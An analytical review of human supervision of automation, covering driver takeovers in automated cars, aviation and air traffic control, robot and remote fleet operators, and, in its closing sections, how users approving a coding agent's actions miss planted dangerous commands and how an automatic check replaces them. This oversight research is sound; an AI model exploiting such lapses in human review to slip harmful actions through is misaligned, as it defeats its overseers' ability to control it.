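In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) surprised 96 drivers with either a lane departure or a slow vehicle that suddenly came into view. Afterwards, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, although their reported trust did not fall significantly. Several drivers had not braked for the slow vehicle and had let the adaptive cruise control deal with it. Doing nothing can be the right decision when the car can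 cope, which makes it harder for drivers to learn when they need to act.

### Whether better automation can do more harm

Victor and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to cars, arguing that as automation improves, drivers pay less attention and become less able to take over. They cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 studies, mostly of work other than driving, in which more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at recovering from failures.

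Even if that is true of cars, total harm can still fall, because it depends on how often the automation fails as well as on how often the driver misses the failure. These invented figures show both possibilities:

| Automation | Failures per million km | Share the driver misses | Missed failures per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Better | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Much better | 10 | 30% | 3 |

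Halving the number of failures here leaves many more of them uncaught, because drivers stop watching. Cutting failures a hundredfold leaves fewer uncaught than with the basic system, although drivers are just as inattentive. Even if drivers missed every failure, a system that failed less than a fiftieth as often as the basic one would leave fewer uncaught. The most dangerous system is one of intermediate reliability, which drivers trust enough to stop watching even though it still fails too often to be left unwatched.

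Manual driving is a demanding standard to match. Victor and colleagues cite Swedish data in which cars on motorways had one crash with severe or fatal injuries every 126 million km. If supervisors missed 28% of dangerous failures and every miss caused a crash of that kind, the automation could fail dangerously at most once every 35 million km to match manual driving. The true requirement would be less strict, since many missed failures would cause only minor damage or none.

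It is still uncertain how much drivers' performance declines as cars improve. Russell and colleagues varied both how well the car steered and what they told drivers about it, and neither affected how quickly drivers responded to the surprise. On public roads, though, drivers took their hands off the wheel more often if they had been trained to expect a more capable car, regardless of what the car could do. What drivers were told seems to have influenced this behavior more than half an hour or so of better steering would.

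### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
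| 5.6 s | The car first detects the pedestrian |
| 1.2 s | The car determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |

The Uber car approached the pedestrian at 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph. Its software had classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make the crash less severe, not prevent it. In that situation the system relied on the operator, who by then had about a second to react.

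The operator responded about one second after looking up, which is an ordinary reaction time. The problem was her inattention during the previous five seconds and much of the trip before that, while a television show played on her phone. To stop in time, a driver who took 1.2 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have had to notice the pedestrian about 2.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

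The operator saw the hazard too late, whereas the Volvo drivers saw it and waited. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber, which had reduced the crew from two people to one, switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving and rarely checked the videos of its operators. The car was on its second lap of an established test route, and an uneventful first lap would have given her little reason to watch more closely.

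### Hands-free cars on public roads

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In both, a Ford travelling at more than 70 mph at night hit a stationary vehicle, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. Three people in the vehicles ahead died. Moments before each crash, the car in front of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicle, much as the lead car did on the Volvo test track.

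In San Antonio, the Ford driver was repeatedly looking at the infotainment screen. In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone, and NTSB investigators found that the driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The agency named overreliance on the automation as a factor in both crashes. That finding is more convincing for San Antonio, because a drunk driver going 72 mph through a work zone might well have crashed without any automation.

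Ford's driver monitoring failed in a different way each time. In San Antonio, a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert. If such a system allows 5 seconds away from the road, a driver who alternates 4 seconds on the screen with half a second on the road will never set off an alert, despite watching the road only 11% of the time. The reminders in the Volvo experiments checked for this pattern by also responding when a driver had looked mostly elsewhere over a longer period. In Philadelphia, the camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

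Two crashes are weak evidence of how dangerous these systems are overall. The NTSB thinks the national data on such crashes are probably incomplete because manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes and how many they report. A low count for one manufacturer could therefore reflect safer cars or poorer reporting. Evidence about where drivers look is more consistent. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite studies by Noble and colleagues and by Gaspar and Carney that agree with the experiment by Morando and colleagues.

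After the investigation, the NTSB called for federal performance standards for partial automation, better detection of distraction, and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding and keep drivers more attentive.

### What reminders change

Attention reminders affect where drivers look. In the first Volvo experiment, which had no reminders, 11.3% of a typical driver's glances away from the road lasted more than 2 seconds. In the second, which had them, 7.0% did, and nobody looked away for longer than 8 seconds. Drivers compensated by glancing away more often, about 660 times an hour instead of 570, so the share of time they spent looking ahead rose only from 79% to 82%.

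When reminded to hold the wheel, 28 of 30 drivers had their hands on it shortly before the hazard. But 9 of those 30 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who had taken the same class and were allowed to keep their hands off the wheel. The reminded drivers did not steer any earlier than the others.

It is harder to say whether gaze reminders prevent crashes. The only Volvo drivers without them were in the car that braked by itself, so no one knows what share of drivers would have hit the object without reminders. It could have been well above 28%. The experiments show that many drivers crash despite reminders, but not that reminders don't help.

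Holding the wheel may also matter more when the car steers the wrong way, because drivers can feel that through their hands, whereas they can't feel an obstacle such as a rubbish bag 60 metres ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored gaze reminders then had to put their hands on the wheel, and more of them corrected a silent drift out of the lane.

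Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, also found a benefit from keeping a hand on the wheel, in a desktop simulator. Drivers did a memory task on a laptop while supervising a car that would fail to avoid a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle. Ten of the 13 drivers with their hands off the wheel did not respond to the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on it. A minute later, 2 drivers in each group did not respond to the motorcycle. Both groups were distracted for about the same share of the time, so holding the wheel may have reminded drivers that they could steer. They may also have taken it as a sign of which response the experimenters expected, since some participants seemed unsure what they were allowed to do.

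### Making the automation the backup

Cabrall and colleagues mainly wanted to test a different division of labour, in which the human drives and the automation steps in when the human is distracted. Of their 91 participants, some supervised the automation, some drove with this backup and some drove with no automation. A camera tracked their eyes. In one version of the backup, the car took control whenever the driver looked away for too long. In another, it took control only if it was also about to leave the road or hit something.

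People who had to drive paid more attention than those who supervised. Supervisors were distracted 75% of the time, compared with 54% for drivers with the backup and 53% for drivers with no automation. Supervisors failed to respond to 16 of 52 hazards (31%). Drivers with the backup did not notice the hazard or did not try to avoid it in 3 of 102 cases (3%).

Drivers with the backup hit the obstacle in 45 of those 102 encounters, while drivers with no automation had no collisions in 24. In 19 of the 45 collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the car. Faults in how the system switched control caused another 18. In 5 more, the researchers could not tell whether the driver had noticed the hazard, so the 3% could be as high as 8%.

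A programming error explains part of this. The car handed back control only after the driver had looked at the road for 4 seconds instead of the intended 2, and the motorcycle appeared 2 seconds ahead. The version that responded to gaze alone had 12 collisions in 52 encounters. The version that also waited for a predicted conflict had 33 in 50, but drivers preferred it because it interfered less and didn't keep slowing them down.

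The experiment supports the idea that driving keeps people engaged, but it doesn't show that this backup made them safer. Each drive lasted under three minutes, and the researchers had programmed the automation to miss both obstacles, so it could not have helped anyone avoid them. A backup makes an attentive driver less safe if it takes control and then hits a tree.

Automatic emergency braking is a simpler form of the same idea, because the human drives and the car intervenes only when a collision is close. It didn't intervene in either of the BlueCruise crashes. The NTSB found that the Fords' collision avoidance systems probably couldn't handle a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed, though a recent federal safety standard covers such situations.

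## Control in the seconds after a takeover

A driver's first input may be only a touch on the brake or a slight turn of the wheel. The driver still has to locate the other vehicles and get used to how the car responds before control is back to normal. Estimates of how long this takes range from about 6 seconds to more than 5 minutes, partly because researchers measured different things and observed drivers for different lengths of time.

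### The first input and the first real manoeuvre

In *Coming Back into the Loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) timed the first input and the start of the real manoeuvre separately. Their 75 participants rode in a simulated automated car at 70 mph. Some could see the road throughout, while a grey fog on the screens partly or wholly hid it from others. When the fog cleared, the car signalled that it was uncertain and that the driver should check the road. In two of the six events on each drive, the vehicle ahead braked hard 3 seconds later.

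Drivers who had seen the road throughout switched off the automation after an average of 3.70 seconds and began substantial braking or steering after 4.95 seconds. For drivers who had no other task but whose view of the road was hidden by thick fog, the averages were 4.53 and 5.10 seconds. Seeing the road made drivers take over sooner but had no reliable effect on when they began to avoid the vehicle. Some of those who took over early were presumably holding the wheel and waiting to see what would happen, which was sensible because there was nothing to avoid for the first 3 seconds.

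Starting the manoeuvre late predicted a crash, but taking over slowly did not. Of the 124 takeovers analysed, 16 ended in a crash, and in all 16 the driver began the manoeuvre less than about 3.3 seconds before the car would have collided at its current closing speed. Some drivers who started equally late avoided a crash by steering.

Drivers also start steering before they have finished looking around. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements and arm muscle activity of 15 drivers taking over and steering around an obstacle in a simulator. (A different team wrote the meta-analysis of takeover times.) The drivers hardly steered for the first second. From about 2 to 6 seconds they turned the wheel too far and corrected, and after that they were steadier. Skilled drivers began steering 1 to 1.5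 seconds before their eyes had settled on the road ahead, and novices 2.5 to 3.5 seconds before. These figures are rough because there were only a few drivers at each level of experience, but they suggest that novices often start steering with a very incomplete picture of the traffic.

### Getting used to the steering again

Even a driver who knows where every other car is may steer badly at first. In *Getting back into the loop*, a review of research on steering, Mole, Lappi and colleagues (2019) explain that drivers learn how much to turn the wheel for a given change in what they see. Drivers keep adjusting this as the speed or the road surface changes, and they look a second or two ahead to where they want to go. Automation interrupts this process, so someone who gives up control at low speed on a dry road and gets it back at motorway speed in the rain has steering habits that no longer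 fit the conditions.

Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested how drivers steered a real car after its steering had changed. According to a Stanford News article (Kubota, 2016), 22 people repeatedly drove a 15-second course with one lane change, and the car drove itself back to the start each time. After four runs, the experimenters changed the steering ratio, which is how far the driver has to turn the steering wheel for each degree that the front wheels turn. They changed it from 15:1 to 2:1, so the same movement turned the front wheels seven and a half times as far. Drivers were warned and could try the new steering on the straight, but their steering through the lane change was still clearly different. When the experimenters restored the original ratio, drivers turned the wheel too little.

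Changing how heavy the steering felt caused no such trouble. Drivers seem to need practice when the car responds differently to the same steering movement, but not when the movement only takes more or less effort.

The change in ratio was meant to imitate a rise in speed. At a fixed steering angle, a car's sideways acceleration grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a factor of 7.5 corresponds to driving about 2.7 times as fast, such as 70 mph instead of 26. Speed could change that much while a car drives itself from a town onto a motorway, but not while it stays on the motorway. Also, none of the drivers missed the turn.

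*Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving* (Mole, Markkula and colleagues, 2019), a second paper from the Leeds group, puts the adjustment in Russell and colleagues' experiment at one to two minutes. That is four to eight runs of a 15-second course.

Drivers might avoid this if they could adjust just by watching the road go by. To test this, Mole and colleagues made the ground in a simulator appear to move 50% faster or slower than the car was going. Drivers drifted towards one side of the road when the ground speed was altered while they steered. Altering it only during the 10 to 12 seconds of automation beforehand had no clear effect, so watching alone apparently did not change how they steered. However, the effect during steering was only about 10 centimetres, and the drivers had little time to adjust by watching.

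### Measures of takeover quality

Researchers judge the quality of a takeover from the car's movements. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and found many measures in use, often calculated in different ways. These are the main ones:

| Measure | What it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
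| Minimum time to collision | Distance to the obstacle divided by closing speed, at its lowest point | Danger from any other direction |
| Peak deceleration | The hardest braking after the takeover | Whether the driver needed to brake that hard |
| Steering angle | How far the driver turns the wheel, or how much the angle varies | Whether the road or the manoeuvre called for it |
| Lane deviation | How far the car strays from the lane centre, or how much its position varies | Whether staying in the lane was right |

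Minimum time to collision measures how close a car came to hitting the vehicle ahead, but not whether the driver's response endangered anyone else. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from a stationary lorry, has a time to collision of 2.5 seconds. If the driver swerves into the next lane at that moment, the recorded minimum is 2.5 seconds whether the lane was empty or the swerve forced a motorcyclist off the road. The measure also assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, so it understates the danger when the vehicle ahead is braking.

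The measures can also conflict. A driver who does nothing and hits the lorry scores perfectly on peak deceleration, steering angle and lane deviation, while one who changes lanes smoothly and in good time has a large lane deviation. For these reasons, a single measure is hard to interpret without knowing what the situation required.

### How long control takes to settle

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) gives the longest of the well-known estimates, based on 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. Each time, the driver steered by hand for a minute before the automation came back on.

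After both kinds of handover, drivers made few quick steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then a burst of them. Their steering and lane position settled after 35 to 40 seconds. The researchers describe the first 10 seconds as a lag before drivers resumed control. That is probably too strong, because the steering measure picked out rapid corrections and would have missed slow ones. At 70 mph the car covers over 300 metres in 10 seconds, and the road had gentle bends, so drivers must have been steering during that time.

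Drivers kept their eyes fairly steadily on the road after the six-minute handovers, but their gaze was erratic for up to 40 seconds after the gaze-triggered ones. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect the handover. But a gaze-triggered handover always catches a driver who is looking away, so either distraction or surprise could explain the result. Variation in lane position also did not differ reliably between the two conditions.

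Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021) set out to measure settling times more precisely in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers’ State and Task Performance*. In their simulator, 38 people did a memory task during the automated part of each drive, then got a 10-second countdown and drove by hand for a minute. To find when a signal settled, they fitted a straight line to its early changes and looked for the moment after which the fit stopped improving because the signal had levelled off.

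On the motorway, average lane position took 13 seconds to settle after the easiest version of the memory task, 17 after the middle one and 22 after the hardest. Heart rate and its variability mostly took 20 to 30 seconds. Speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead did not settle within the minute.

The 22-second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because average lane position differed by only about 3 centimetres between the easiest and hardest tasks. The researchers do not consider that difference a safety problem. They also left out the first 10 seconds of lane-position data to exclude the initial corrections, so the result could not have been shorter than 10 seconds. The variability of lane position is more worrying. Although it settled within about 10 seconds, it settled at 0.3 to 0.5 metres, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 metres in normal driving.

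Heart rate is a poor substitute for these measures because, on the motorway, it settled sooner after the harder memory tasks, while lane position settled later.

More warning helps with some parts of driving. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues had 16 people ride through a simulated traffic jam at 40 mph and take over as it cleared, with either 5 or 50 seconds' notice. Drivers could not take over early, so each notice period was the same length for everyone. With 50 seconds' notice, drivers sped up sooner and averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute, compared with 60.7 mph with 5 seconds' notice. By the end of the minute, the difference in speed had almost disappeared.

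The notice period had no clear effect on lane keeping. After the short notice, drivers who had been free to watch the road took up to 25 seconds to settle in their lane, whereas those who had been playing Tetris showed no clear settling period. The game may have kept them alert, or the drivers who weren't playing may have already been turning the wheel to try to switch the automation off. With 16 people and many comparisons, the difference could also be due to chance.

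The shortest estimates come from *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, which combined 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments on city roads. Drivers were playing a puzzle game on a phone when they got a 5-second warning. Braking and gaze settled after about 2 seconds, pupil size after 6, steering after 8 and speed after 8 to 10. Heart rate took at least 10 seconds, and skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had not settled when the analysis stopped.

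Differences in method explain at least some of the disagreement:

| Study | What settled | Time to settle | How long the researchers watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merat and colleagues | Steering corrections and lane position | 35–40 s | 60 s |
| Pampel and colleagues | Lane position | Up to 25 s | 60 s |
| Melnicuk and colleagues | Average lane position | 13–22 s | 60 s |
| *Post-Takeover Proficiency* | Steering | 8 s | Under 20 s |

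In the 2024 study, a signal counted as settled once it no longer differed from any later window. The last window began 12 seconds after the takeover, so the study could not have found a settling time of 40 seconds. The result is also harder to interpret because the drivers were on city streets and took over to change lanes, park or pass a school, so some of the early steering was what the road required.

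The same paper cites two other kinds of estimate. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt fully in control, and the averages in three experiments were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In another experiment, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes. Recovery seems unlikely to explain all of that, and some of those drivers may have been bad at driving the simulator.

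### Why late responses are harsh

A driver who starts late has less road left to stop in. If a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and the driver does nothing for t seconds, the steady braking needed to stop in time is

a = v² / (2(d − vt)).

At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 120 metres from the obstacle, this gives:

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Braking needed |
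|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 1 s | 90 m | 5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 60 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 3 s | 30 m | 15 m/s² |

An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at about 9 m/s², so the driver must be braking fully within 2.3 seconds. After a 3-second delay, the car hits the obstacle at about 19 m/s (68 km/h) even under full braking. The third second of delay increases the braking needed far more than the first does.

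The obstacle here starts 4 seconds away. If it started 7 seconds away (210 metres), a driver who waited 3 seconds would need to brake at only 3.75 m/s², half of what the driver with the 4-second budget needs after waiting 2 seconds. This is the trade-off between the speed and quality of a takeover. Drivers with a short time budget respond sooner, but usually not by enough to offset the shorter budget, so they brake or swerve harder.

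*Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7. Cao and colleagues cite another, by Roche and Brandenburg, in which people braked harder when they had less time. Similarly, in the silent-failure experiment, Mole and colleagues found that drivers who reacted more slowly strayed further across the lane and turned the wheel more, although the car left the road in only 0.25% of trials.

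A harsh response may not be a bad one. Louw and colleagues found that drivers braked and steered more sharply the closer they were to a collision, much as people do in manual driving. They argue that researchers should judge drivers against the situation they faced, and an emergency calls for hard braking. But urgency may not explain all of the harshness, because drivers taking over in Gold and colleagues' study responded more harshly than manual drivers who had no more time.

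Some of the late drivers also chose the wrong response. Every driver who crashed in Louw and colleagues' study had braked without steering. In the example above, a driver who has waited 3 seconds can no longer stop in time, but could still move the car 2 metres sideways in the remaining second by swerving violently, with a sideways acceleration of about 4 m/s². This only helps if the next lane is empty.

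### Recovery and preference in the record

For about the first 10 seconds after a takeover, a learning system's record of the driver's actions mostly shows recovery, not how the driver likes to drive. The driver is still looking around, correcting earlier corrections and getting used to the steering, and in an emergency the physics also leaves few choices about how to drive. Between 10 and 40 seconds, the record is probably a mixture, with more recovery if the driver was distracted before the takeover. After that, it is likely to show mostly ordinary driving, unless the car's response to the wheel has changed a lot since the driver last steered.

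The share of a manual driving record affected by recovery depends on how long the driver keeps control. If a driver steers for a minute, a 10-second recovery affects a sixth of the record and a 40-second recovery affects two-thirds. If the driver corrects the car and hands back control after 8 seconds, the whole record may fall within the recovery period.

Speed is especially easy to misread after a takeover. A system that estimated preferred speed from one minute of driving in Pampel and colleagues' study could put it 3 mph lower for the group with 5 seconds' notice, although they were the same people. The problem is milder in unhurried takeovers. Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018), in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, found that drivers who took control to overtake a slow vehicle began the manoeuvre slightly later than they did in manual driving.

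Some steering error after a takeover may come from the equipment rather than the driver. In *Adaptive automation*, drivers whose car made them steer whenever they looked away had larger lane errors while steering than they did in fully manual driving. The researchers suspect that some of the largest errors occurred because the steering wheel was not always centred when the driver regained control.

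The boundary at 10 or 40 seconds is also uncertain for a more basic reason, which is that the four studies in the table of settling times looked for when driving stopped changing and did not compare it with how the same person drives that road without automation. A driver can settle into a style that is still more cautious or less steady than usual. Speed also keeps changing in normal traffic long after a driver has recovered, which may be why it never settled in the study by Melnicuk and colleagues. Nearly all the timings are also averages from simulators.

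Even the first few seconds contain some information about what the driver wants. A driver who swerves around a bag in the road evidently wants to avoid it, and the force of the swerve gives some idea of how close the collision seemed. But we can infer little from the swerve about how that driver likes to change lanes.

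## Pilots, controllers and supervisors of robots and software

Most people in the driving experiments supervised one car, alone, with a few seconds to act and little training for the job. Airline pilots train for years and work in pairs, and someone supervising a programming agent can often take as long as they like. These supervisors still miss a good deal, which suggests that inexperience and haste don't fully explain the driving results. They often miss things for different reasons than the drivers did.

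### Airline pilots

On an airliner, one pilot handles the controls and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot has to call out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, observed 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots doing this in a full-motion simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made every callout.

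Pilots made 82% of their callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were talking or operating equipment as a callout came due. Time on watch doesn't explain the misses, because pilots did about as well on the third callout of a flight phase as on the first. The phases averaged 16.5 minutes, and pilots rarely watched for more than a few minutes before something interrupted them.

Experimenters asked pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were not about the flight 43% of the time when they had nothing else to do, and 10% when they were busy. Responsibility for flying also seems to reduce off-task thoughts. At the aircraft's highest level of automation, both pilots were mostly watching, but the same people reported off-task thoughts 41% of the time as the monitoring pilot and 21% as the pilot flying.

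Some of this daydreaming was well timed. During the approach to the airport, 32 of the pilots' 38 off-task thoughts came in the gaps between altitude changes. During the earlier descent, altitude changes came one after another, and daydreaming was associated with more missed callouts. Experienced supervisors can apparently relax at the right moments if they know when they will be needed, but this doesn't help them when automation fails without warning.

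Missing a callout is different from missing a failure, and some pilots may not have thought the callouts mattered much. The other pilot in the cockpit was working with the experimenters and did not volunteer help, whereas a colleague on a real flight might have caught some of the misses. If two people each missed 25% of events independently, both would miss about 6% of them, and four people would all miss 0.4%. But people in one cockpit share the same distractions and may each rely on the others. Casner and Schooler describe a 2013 crash in San Francisco in which none of the four pilots present noticed that the aircraft had become dangerously slow, although an instrument in front of them showed the speed.

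### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, published its final report in 2012. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit.

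| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects and one co-pilot says he has the controls |
| 11 s | He is moving the stick almost from stop to stop to level the wings, and raising the nose |
| 31 s | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 44 s | The aircraft has stopped rolling from side to side |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts and sounds continuously for 54 s |
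| About 97 s | The captain returns |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The co-pilot took control almost at once, which was an excellent response by takeover time alone. But the aircraft was already near the highest altitude at which it could fly, and his nose-up inputs made it climb about 3,000 feet and lose speed. Within a minute, it could no longer stay up unless a pilot pushed the nose down firmly, and the correction it needed grew with every second.

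BEA, as quoted by FlightGlobal, attributes the excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". The pilots also lacked training in the delicate handling that high altitude requires. Like the drivers whose steering ratio changed, they took back control of a machine that behaved differently from what they were used to. The aircraft's controls had switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, and BEA thinks the co-pilot may still have believed the aircraft could not stall.

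Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and two brief stall warnings just after the disconnection may have made them doubt the long one. The co-pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. Later the warning stopped because the speed measurements had become invalid, and it started again when he correctly lowered the nose.

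The second co-pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, and the nose came down, but not far enough. The second co-pilot then went back to diagnosing the fault and calling the captain. When the captain returned, the aircraft was already falling, and he had not seen how the fall began.

This flight shows that taking over quickly and having four more minutes to act can be useless to people who don't understand what the machine is doing. Investigators studied the flight because it crashed, so we can't use it to estimate how often crews handle the same fault badly.

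### Air traffic controllers

Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, measured the brain signals of ten professional air traffic controllers as they supervised simulated traffic based on real data from Munich airport. In one 45-minute session, the automation did nearly everything, and the controllers were to step in only if two aircraft came too close together. In another, the system could return tasks to the controller every five minutes, depending on how alert the controller appeared from the brain signals.

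A vigilance index calculated from the signals fell from the beginning to the end of both sessions. Giving controllers more to do therefore didn't prevent the fall, which counts against the idea that people lose focus only because they have too little work.

The index is open to doubt, however. The researchers built it by training an algorithm to tell the first five minutes of a monotonous session from the last five, so it could have learned to detect anything that changes with time, such as a controller settling into the chair. In a laboratory test with 13 students, a lower index was associated with slower reactions, but the correlation was only −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Sebastiani and colleagues also did not report whether the controllers missed any conflicts between aircraft. The study is reasonable evidence that professionals' brain activity changes during a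 long watch, but weak evidence that they become unsafe.

### Robot operators who wait on purpose

A person supervising a robot stuck in a tunnel usually has more time to intervene than one supervising a car. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics, and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same recording, and in each tunnel they could intervene once by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

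Novices stepped in earliest, at obvious signs such as the robot stopping. The other two groups gave the robot more time to recover. P14, an intermediate participant, deliberately waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Judged only by response time, P14 would look slow or inattentive.

Operators who waited before intervening generally had better results. The robot explored more ground after interventions by the intermediate and experienced groups than it did alone. Novices' interventions made no reliable difference, but novices were about as confident as the experienced operators. In one tunnel, the robot's only serious mistake was choosing a long passage it had already explored. Few operators noticed, and the robot covered more ground there when nobody intervened.

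The comparison between groups is weak because only five of the operators were experienced. The statistical analysis also seems to treat the 108 interventions as coming from 108 different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Even so, P14's explanation is direct evidence that a late response can be deliberate. The Volvo drivers who waited for the car to brake made a similar decision, but they had only about a second to realize they were wrong.

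### One person and several vehicles

Companies that run driverless vehicles use remote operators to help when a vehicle cannot continue. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) explains why steering from a distance is hard. The operator sees the road through cameras and cannot feel the car's speed, its acceleration or the slope of the road. The video also arrives late, and at 50 km/h a delay of 0.2 seconds puts the car almost 3 metres beyond where it appears to be. The paper proposes that the operator instead give the vehicle commands and leave the steering to the automation.

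Remote operators can also be responsible for several vehicles. According to *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), no jurisdiction requires one operator per vehicle. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) cites Hashimoto and colleagues, who asked how many vehicles one person can manage and how many more operators are needed once one operator is busy driving, but neither question has a settled answer.

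Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how response time grows. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* measures the workload as A = λ/μ, where λ is the rate at which calls arrive and μ is the rate at which one operator can deal with them. Suppose each vehicle needs help once per hour of driving on average, at random times, and each call takes an average of 2 minutes. Thirty vehicles then generate about an hour of work per hour, so A is about 1. A standard model with one operator, in which a vehicle that is waiting makes no further calls, gives these results:

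| Vehicles per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 17 s |
| 10 | 32% | 46 s |
| 20 | 62% | 2.5 min |
| 30 | 87% | 7 min |

Doubling the fleet from 10 to 20 more than triples the wait, although the operator is still idle more than a third of the time. The model assumes that call lengths vary widely, as they would if most problems were trivial and a few were difficult. It leaves out the time the operator needs to understand each new scene. It also assumes that vehicles have problems independently, but a flood or a power cut could stop many at once. If ten vehicles called together and each call took 2 minutes, the last would wait 18 minutes.

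Even with five vehicles, the average wait is longer than the 10 seconds that a Level 3 car must give its driver. A shared operator can therefore help a vehicle that has stopped safely, but cannot be relied on to prevent an imminent crash. Watching several vehicles for silent failures is even harder, because the operator would have to notice a problem with one vehicle while dealing with another. The pilots' drop from 82% to 42% suggests that operators' performance could fall sharply, although no one in that experiment was supervising a fleet.

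### Approving a software agent's actions

A software agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked most users by default to approve its actions one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests.

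Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

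Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and what looks like a steep vigilance decrement may be a difference between testers. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers were working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure for human review, because it was replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

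Signal detection theory shows why telling people to be more careful might not be enough. If the testers refused harmless commands as often as real users refuse requests (3%), their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. Moving the criterion to zero without improving d′ would catch 65% of dangerous commands but also block 35% of harmless ones, which users wouldn't tolerate for long. More likely, most testers weren't reading the requests. Someone who reads one request in seven, judges it perfectly and approves the rest would catch 14% of dangerous commands.

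Users do seem to read plans, since they rejected 39% of those that Claude Code presented before starting work. Some rejections must have been about taste rather than errors. Plans come up less often than commands and give the user more to decide. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

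### What changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

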